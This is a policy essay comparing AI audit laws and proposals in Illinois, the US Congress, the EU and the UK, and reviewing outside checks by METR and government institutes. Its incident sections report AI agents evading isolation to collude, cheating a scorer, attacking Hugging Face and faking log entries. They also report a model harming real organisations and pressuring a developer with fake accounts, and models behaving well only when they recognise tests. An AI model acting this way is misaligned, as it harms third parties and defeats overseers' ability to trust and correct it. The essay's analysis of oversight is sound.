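An existing agency is cheaper than a new commission and can start sooner, but the commission would have reserved seats for workers and civil society. The final law requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, while the agency need only consult labour and consumer groups "as appropriate". Many Britons feel unrepresented in decisions about AI. If Californians feel the same, this law gives them little reason to change their minds.

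### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Like the frontier AI laws of California and New York, it requires these companies to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of serious harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of damage in one incident, and it counts only certain causes, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

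Unlike those two laws, it also requires a yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have shown that it is competent and employ or hire people with technical expertise in frontier safety.

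The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This is much better than what outside evaluators usually get. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. These precautions are reasonable for secrets such as model weights, but an auditor without notes would find it hard to defend its conclusions later. The right covers "materials", so it is less clear that an auditor could insist on testing a model.

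The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the safety plan;
- the names of the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor managed them;
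- the methods and the kinds of information that the auditor reviewed, with the lead auditor's signature.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days. It must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, so officials may not see the passages they would need to judge whether the redactions were justified.

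The audit's main limit is that the developer writes the safety plan it is audited against, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the Act and followed the plan, so a developer with a weak plan could follow it perfectly and receive a clean report. The certifier of PIP's breast implants was in a similar position.

There is a case for starting with compliance, though. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still hard to build. An auditor can be much more confident about whether a company ran a promised test than about whether a model is safe. Publishing the plans also lets outsiders criticise weak ones.

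The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. The embarrassment of a bad report would probably hurt a developer more than the fine, so the quality of the published version is important. The penalties apply to developers, and auditors have no state licence to lose. An auditor that writes a lenient report in Illinois mainly risks its reputation, and that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's misleading accounts.

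Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. A shortage could protect auditors from pressure, as it did for Europe's medical certifiers. But there will also be very few clients, so an auditor with three would lose a third of its business if one left.

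Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the state can charge large developers fees to cover its own costs. This gives Illinois's overseer a steadier income than California's. They also report that Illinois enacted the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed matching state laws as a route to a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". A company that operates everywhere is better off with the same duties in several states than with different duties in each.

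The California and Illinois laws would work better together, because Illinois requires audits but doesn't license the auditors, while California will vet auditors but has not required audits. A developer could hire a California independent verification organization (IVO) for its Illinois audit, and a customer might reasonably trust that audit more. But the developer doesn't have to, and California's criteria may not be ready until the day Illinois's requirement begins.

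### Two proposals in Congress

A federal bill, the Great American AI Act, could combine the two. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it timely access to unredacted materials, staff and records.

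The draft goes further than Illinois in two ways. IVOs would judge whether a developer's safety plan was adequate, as well as whether the developer had followed it. The results would also go to the centre, which could refer a developer to the US attorney general. The public would get less information, since the centre would publish only periodic summaries of the combined findings.

The draft relies heavily on the small federal centre that already tests AI models, but the centre has too little money and independence. Writing it into law would help, but its new job would also give the administration more influence. An official with the power to revoke licences for incompetence can also use it to threaten an auditor over an unwelcome finding, unless the law limits the grounds for revocation and lets the auditor appeal.

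Anthropic published its own framework the same month, under which developers would regularly hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish its own review, stating whether it disagreed with the developer's risk estimate and whether the redactions were appropriate. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets and national security but otherwise leave the evaluator generally free to publish, even about the developer's behaviour during the review. This arrangement is stronger than Illinois's, where the developer edits and publishes the report.

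The framework also suggested that evaluators receive public or pooled funding and that the government explore a licensing system for them. In an accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and said that if a model failed, its release should be "blocked or reversed".

A bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress by autumn 2026 was weaker on some of these points. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates objected, and Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it said was not precise enough.

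A licensing system for evaluators takes time to set up, can exclude small evaluators, and gives politicians a way to punish critics. But without licences, nobody can remove an evaluator that approves everything, and a developer is free to choose it. Requiring evaluators to publish their own signed reviews gives them some reason to be careful, because other experts can criticise the reviews, but those experts will not have seen the confidential evidence.

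Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. If Congress does pass one, its effect will depend largely on whether it replaces the Illinois audit or adds to it. The Illinois Act already lets the state accept compliance with a federal rule that the state considers substantially equivalent.

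### Where the EU requires a notified body

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict rules for "high-risk" AI but requires outside checks for only some of these systems. Where AI is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check, such as many medical devices and lifts, that check also covers the AI. The maker pays an outside organization, called a notified body, to carry it out.

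Most other high-risk systems need no outside check before sale. The makers of software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers, marks exams or helps decide asylum claims assess their own compliance, write the technical documents and declare that the product meets the law. National authorities can inspect them later. OSHA refused to accept this approach for electrical equipment in American workplaces, and in both cases there is little evidence about how well it protects people.

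Biometric systems, such as those that identify faces at a distance or infer emotions, need an outside check only in some cases. A maker that has fully applied official European technical standards may assess its own system. If those standards do not exist yet or the maker has not fully followed them, it must use a notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police or immigration use. More biometric products will therefore need an outside check until the standards are finished.

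Europe's standards organisations missed their original 2025 deadline for the standards, and companies complained that they could not prepare for the rules without knowing what would satisfy them. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 the European Parliament and national governments backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Notified bodies will need the extra time too, since those that check medical devices had long queues before AI was added to their work.

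Under the EU AI Act, a notified body has stronger legal rights than an auditor in California. It can see the technical documents and the training and testing data, and can demand more tests. It can also get access to the trained model if it gives reasons and other methods have proved insufficient. National authorities designate these bodies and can suspend or withdraw the designation. Of the systems described here, the Act has the clearest financial penalty for auditors that fail in their duties. Notified bodies that neglect certain duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

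### Frontier models in Europe

Notified bodies don't check general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful ones must test their own models and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Illinois's threshold. A voluntary code of practice adds outside evaluation, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

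The Commission's AI Office provides the public check. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises it. If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal alert, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf.

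The developer neither selects nor pays these experts, unlike all the other auditors in this section. The arrangement is close to that of the Gujarat experiment, where auditors were assigned, but the Commission would use it for particular investigations rather than every year. Its weakness is that the experts depend on the Commission's willingness to act. An alert does not oblige the Commission to restrict a model, and EU officials who want Europe to catch up in AI may hesitate to use their powers.

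### Britain tries to build a profession

Britain has no general law requiring AI audits. In September 2025, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a plan to improve the quality of AI auditors. The department counted more than 500 companies selling AI assurance, its term for testing, auditing and certifying AI, and worried that customers could not tell good ones from bad.

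The department proposed bringing professional and standards bodies together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills an auditor needs. The code and list could lead to a professional certificate or register for individual auditors. The department thought it was premature to accredit whole firms while the methods were still changing, and set aside £11 million for new assurance techniques.

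A profession can discipline its members in a way that a market can't, and an auditor with a personal certificate could lose it for writing a lenient report, even if the employer wanted one. But the General Medical Council's history suggests that a profession left to regulate itself tends to protect its members. Accountancy had certificates and ethical codes long before Enron, and they didn't prevent that scandal. Britain's plan also gives auditors no right of access, though the department recognised companies' reluctance to share information as a problem.

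### The laws and proposals compared

In every scheme below except the EU's expert evaluations, the company can choose its own auditor. None of them requires anyone to repeat a sample of the auditors' work.

| Law or proposal | Who appoints the auditor? | Who pays? | What access is guaranteed? | What is published? | Who can punish the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Company, if it wants an audit; agency designates IVOs and registers auditors | Company | None | Auditors' details and the criteria for IVOs, but no audit results | Agency can remove it; attorney general or accountancy board can act |
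| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Summary and redacted report | No licensing body |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Unredacted materials, staff and records | Summaries of all findings together | Federal centre can suspend or revoke its licence |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Developer | Public or pooled funding suggested | Unredacted risk report, most capable models, answers to questions | Evaluator's own review | Licensing only an idea; no licence in the October bill |
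| EU notified bodies | Maker, from designated bodies | Maker | Documents and data; the model as a last resort | Certificate details in an EU database, with police and migration uses kept private | National authorities can fine it or end its designation |
| EU expert evaluations of frontier models | Commission | Commission | Information and model access that the Commission can demand | No automatic publication of the full evaluation | Commission can stop using the expert |
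| UK assurance plan | Client | Client | None | Nothing required | A professional body, if one is set up |

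## What have outside checks of AI achieved so far?

The record of outside checks so far comes mostly from a city law on hiring software and from checks that developers agreed to, because Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until 2028. The value of a check depends on whether the checker got access to the evidence, found something the company had not disclosed, could publish it, and led to any change.

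### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools, in July 2023. An employer that uses software to score or rank candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor works out an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

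If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices.

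The other 373 employers may have complied with the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether this describes its hiring. An employer that believes its recruiters give an interview as much weight as the software's score can conclude that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. The researchers therefore could not tell which employers had broken the law, which had no such tool and which had decided they were exempt.

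The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge relied on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the state's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached that department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

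An employer also has a financial reason to stay silent. The fine for a violation starts at up to $500 and never exceeds $1,500, while an audit that shows bias could help a rejected candidate sue. Illinois has avoided part of the problem by basing its audit requirement on revenue and computing power, which a company would find harder to reinterpret than how much weight its recruiters give a score.

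### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed outside reviews of a frontier developer are METR's reviews of Anthropic. Anthropic periodically publishes a report arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. That section argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most remaining misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

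In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

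The disagreement about reasons matters more than the shared conclusion. If a model is safe because its training worked, its successor may be safe too, but if it is only safe because it is not yet capable enough to be dangerous, that protection weakens with every improvement, and developers are improving their models quickly.

METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR therefore told readers something they couldn't have learned from Anthropic's publication, although they still couldn't see the examples.

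This was a light check because the reviewers relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions. The criticism is more credible because Anthropic could have stopped it. But outsiders would probably never hear of a vetoed review, so the published reviews may make companies look more tolerant of criticism than they are.

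### More access and more redactions

Anthropic has since offered METR better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company wants evaluators to own no shares in it and to be financially and operationally independent of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. It can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, but it also decides which information falls into those categories.

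METR's next large assessment showed how much redaction can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research could leave less time to deal with new dangers.

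METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and that one version of the calculation, which included other developers' models, gave 1.4. An outside expert would want to see the underlying data before choosing between these numbers, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors.

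That reason is legitimate, because publishing a faster way to train AI could increase the risk that METR was there to study. But withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR had negotiated the right to state whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing, unlike readers of the BBA's certificate for Grenfell's cladding.

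The assessment corrected the public record. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it said it had plausibly passed that mark. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

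Outside review has also helped uncover problems at Anthropic. METR (2026) found in May that a conclusion in the company's February report was inadequately supported, and published an updated review expecting Anthropic to revise the report. In a separate case, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic's staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

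Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, but they can't show what it might have written without the ties.

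The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators, including with funding, access and independence.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's inquiry at OpenAI followed the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, which led to the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents had done and why.

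METR counted about 1,200 agents that had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that had joined the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. The company had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time because their draft report had noted that the data was incomplete. The investigators evidently gained access by recording what they had not been able to see, which other auditors could do with little effort.

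OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The company could redact any non-public information, and it limited the published report to 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. OpenAI also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, some of which METR made. METR took no payment apart from free computing credits.

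It is hard to tell how much METR found that OpenAI would not have disclosed anyway, because the two investigations overlapped and OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of its agents' reasoning and of the tools they use. METR could not check whether these changes would prevent another attack, because repairs were outside its scope. By contrast, the Bangladesh Accord's engineers returned every few months until a factory had finished its repairs.

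### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside investigators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

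The researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can reasonably forbid staff to share secrets through unapproved channels and still enforce that rule more strictly against people whose messages embarrass it.

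An employee who isn't sure which conversations with METR are allowed will probably say less, and an auditor can't easily notice what nobody mentioned. At Boeing, several employees knew about a simulator test in which a pilot reacted too slowly, and none told the FAA. A clean audit based on interviews with nervous employees could be worse than no audit, because it would reassure people without good reason.

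A law could remove some of the uncertainty by letting employees speak freely to a designated auditor and banning retaliation against them, while requiring the auditor to protect secrets. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not include private evaluators such as METR among those recipients. Auditors could also choose which employees to interview and meet them without a manager present, which would make it harder for the company to tell who said what.

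### What government testers found

The American and British government institutes have the longest record of testing frontier models with developers' cooperation. In late 2024, they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In most cases, the American testers got past the Anthropic model's built-in safeguards with publicly known tricks. Neither institute had the power to delay the release. Both published the results and warned readers not to treat the tests as a verdict on the models' safety.

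Later tests produced clearer changes. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, after getting access to non-public details such as the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors. Most of what the public knows about these fixes comes from OpenAI, which had approved the tests and benefited from describing them as a success.

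The British institute has also published findings more awkward for a developer. In August 2026, it reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, in simulated hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

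The institute was partly responsible because it had deliberately connected the tests to the internet, as it usually did then. It no longer does so by default. Testing a dangerous model can be dangerous, so an overseer of AI auditors would need to inspect their security as well as their judgement. Still, the institute revealed its own mistake along with the model's behaviour, and in October it published a separate analysis on the same day as Anthropic's. A private evaluator whose access depended on Anthropic's goodwill might have found it harder to do the same.

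### How far this falls short of an audit

The checks differ most in how much control the company had over what the public learned.

| Check | Access | New to the public | Who controlled publication? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring audits | Data on candidates | Impact ratios from a few employers | Employer posts the summary | No measured effect on hiring |
| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report | Monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither | No known change yet |
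| METR on research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and staff | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | No known change yet |
| METR at OpenAI | Over a thousand transcripts from chosen dates | Independent account of the agents' behaviour | OpenAI could redact | More monitoring, according to OpenAI |
| UK institute on Mythos 5 | Model without its usual cyber safeguards | Harm to outsiders in nine of 43 runs | Institute published its own report | Institute changed its test set-up |

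Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence a check deserves. At the first level, an auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They considered this the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At the second level, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

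METR's October review belongs near the bottom of this scale, since it relied on Anthropic's own document. In its eleven weeks inside the company, METR came closer to the second level in depth because its staff could question employees and examine internal data, but they investigated only one question. A full audit in Brundage and colleagues' sense would also cover misuse by criminals, theft of models and harms such as addiction to chatbots. The broadest attempt so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but the study covered only one month and one kind of risk.

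Existing checks are also better described as voluntary investigations than as routine audits, though some are very good. A listed company must have its accounts audited every year against a common standard, and the PCAOB can inspect the auditor's files. METR negotiates separate terms with each developer, and nobody repeats its work.

### Why a model is harder to measure than a chimney

AI auditors have no agreed measuring instruments like those used for smoke in Gujarat, and no legal limit to compare readings with. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that developers' safety claims are precise enough to verify. Cotra was one of the METR investigators at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that good scores on existing tests may mean only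 that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose that it misbehaves at rate r when it doesn't recognise one, always behaves well when it does, and recognises a share a of its tests. Testers will then observe

observed rate = (1 − a) × r

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the British institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Suppose the rate of misbehaviour in tests falls from 20% in an old model to 2% in a new one. Training may have made the new model safer. Or the new model may recognise nine tests in ten and behave well in those, but still misbehave 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, in which case it is as dangerous as before.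 Repeating the test would not settle the disagreement, since the new models could recognise the second test too.

The evidence can be unreliable. Some of the OpenAI agents worked out how to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although all were small. The investigators also had far too many transcripts for people to read, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

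An AI auditor may miss the same things as the model it is checking, particularly if the two have similar training. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt a formula from reliability engineering to show how much this matters. If the model and the auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

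chance that both miss it = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two checks each miss a fault one time in five and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss it one time in 25. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss it three times in 25, and with a perfect correlation the auditor's check adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that at a correlation of 0.5, any number of auditors of the same kind is worth no more than two independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation for most audits, so these figures support using different models and human reviewers but don't estimate how often audits fail.

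Cotra thinks investigators should for now focus less on verifying companies' claims and more on producing evidence other scientists can examine. Such evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to rely on a friendly one. Records of ordinary use would be especially valuable, because models are less likely to respond to ordinary work as if it were a test. But the developers hold those records, and METR can publish findings from them only as far as the developers allow.

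## Which designs could be trusted when neither state nor industry is?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in the 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that institutions should seek trust that people have good reason to give, not simply more trust. In her view, people do well to trust only those who are honest, competent and reliable. She also doubted that publishing more information helps by itself, because readers need some way to check it. For an AI auditor, this means that someone outside the oversight arrangement must be able to catch the auditor's mistakes.

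Even a good overseer will struggle to satisfy everyone. Regulation scholar Julia Black explained why in *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008), a study of systems in which several public and private bodies share the work of regulating. Some people judge such a body by whether it has legal authority and follows proper procedure. Others care more about whether its aims are just, it gets results, or it answers to those it affects. These demands can conflict, so a change that satisfies one group may damage the body's standing with another. For example, an AI auditor that guards trade secrets closely will reassure developers but worry campaigners, and publishing everything would have the opposite effect.

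A badly designed system can also do harm while looking reassuring. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that outside assessment could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is New York City's law on hiring audits, which seems too narrow to have changed employers' practices much.

### Competing verifiers held to public goals

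Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets in which licensed private regulators would compete for developers on cost and efficiency. In theory the regulators could not compete by being lenient, because each would keep its licence only if it could show that it achieved the government's safety goals.

The main attraction of a market for private regulators is that it could draw investment into controlling AI. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that civil servants will invent equally advanced ways of controlling it. A market would give engineers a reason to leave AI companies and start regulators that test models, and investors could back several approaches at once. Countries could also share regulators without agreeing on common rules. Canada and Japan, for instance, could license the same one and hold it to different goals.

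The paper's most detailed example is about biological weapons. A government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which would try to make the developer's models misbehave. A group of experts would decide which companies to license by judging whether each company's testing justified high confidence that terrorists could not use a tested model to make certain toxins, even with the most effective tricks known. The experts would re-examine licence holders often at first, and write more specific requirements as they learned.

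A government can count crashes among self-driving cars and compare the regulators responsible for them, but it cannot wait to count biological attacks. The experts would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, so the "outcome" would be an opinion about procedure. A numerical target does not solve this problem. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. The standard gives developers a clear pass mark, but nobody knows how it affects the quality of their systems.

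The main objection is that verifiers will compete to be lenient anyway, as New York's garages and the bond-rating agencies did. Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their clients cheat, but reply that rival regulators would have a reason to expose the cheating, and that a government would find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies. The second reply fails for frontier AI, which has only about five leading developers, so a government would have as many regulators to watch as companies. Hadfield and Clark also warn that a field with two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market of regulators.

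How the government pays verifiers may matter as much as how many there are. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of a regulatory market to compare two kinds of reward. A bounty pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour, so a regulator that deters its clients from unsafe behaviour earns nothing. The paper recommends "vigilant incentives", which pay every regulator unless the government finds that it missed something it should have caught. A careful regulator can then earn a steady income from safe clients. The government must still be able to find what regulators miss, so the scheme improves on backchecks but does not replace them.

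Staffing creates another conflict of interest, since many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making staff sell those shares, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards of private regulators, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. These rules would reduce personal conflicts, but the regulator itself would still need clients.

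### Why kosher certifiers police one another

Competition does not always make certifiers lenient. In the American kosher food market, which Lytton (2014) describes in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, rival certifiers seem to have become stricter. In 1925, New York City's markets department estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not. By the late 1930s, the city and state together had 16 full-time inspectors for 18,000 kosher food businesses. Private agencies later took over most of the work. The United States now has more than 300 of them, and the largest, the Orthodox Union, certifies about half a million products a year.

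Food companies choose and pay these agencies, as factories in Gujarat once chose and paid their auditors. But Food Safety News' *Kosher Certification* (2013) describes shoppers who spot errors, such as a dairy ingredient listed on a product labelled milk-free, and who tell each other which certifiers are reliable. Only 8% of the people who buy food because it is kosher are religious Jews, so a small, demanding group protects many others who never check.

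The agencies also rely on one another. A biscuit may contain flavourings and oils that other agencies have certified. If one of those certificates is wrong, the biscuit's certificate is wrong too, and the agency that issued it may share the blame. Since 1985 the agencies have had a trade association through which they warn each other about certifiers with low standards.

Mistakes are fairly easy to see and correct. Each major agency publishes several alerts a month about wrongly certified or mislabelled products. Lytton quotes an expert who says these admissions make customers trust the agencies more. This fits O'Neill's argument, since a customer who can see how an agency handles its errors has better grounds for trusting it than one who sees only its logo.

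Lytton reports that the Orthodox Union investigates about 500 questionable uses of its symbol each year and acts on about 50, or one for every 10,000 products it certifies. These figures come from the agency itself and include only the errors that somebody noticed. Competition also explains only part of the decline in fraud. Inspecting meat was slow and expensive, so a dishonest butcher saved a lot by skipping it. A factory can spread the cost of inspection over hundreds of thousands of packets, so cheating saves very little on each one. Many kosher inspectors also believe that misleading a customer is a serious sin, and a licensing law can't require that belief.

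### Which of these conditions AI meets

Some AI customers are alert. Security researchers publish tricks that defeat a new model's safeguards, and businesses test models before relying on them. But a business buying a coding assistant mainly wants it to write good code, whereas a religious shopper wants exactly what the kosher certificate covers. The people a model could endanger most may not be its customers, so they cannot withhold purchases.

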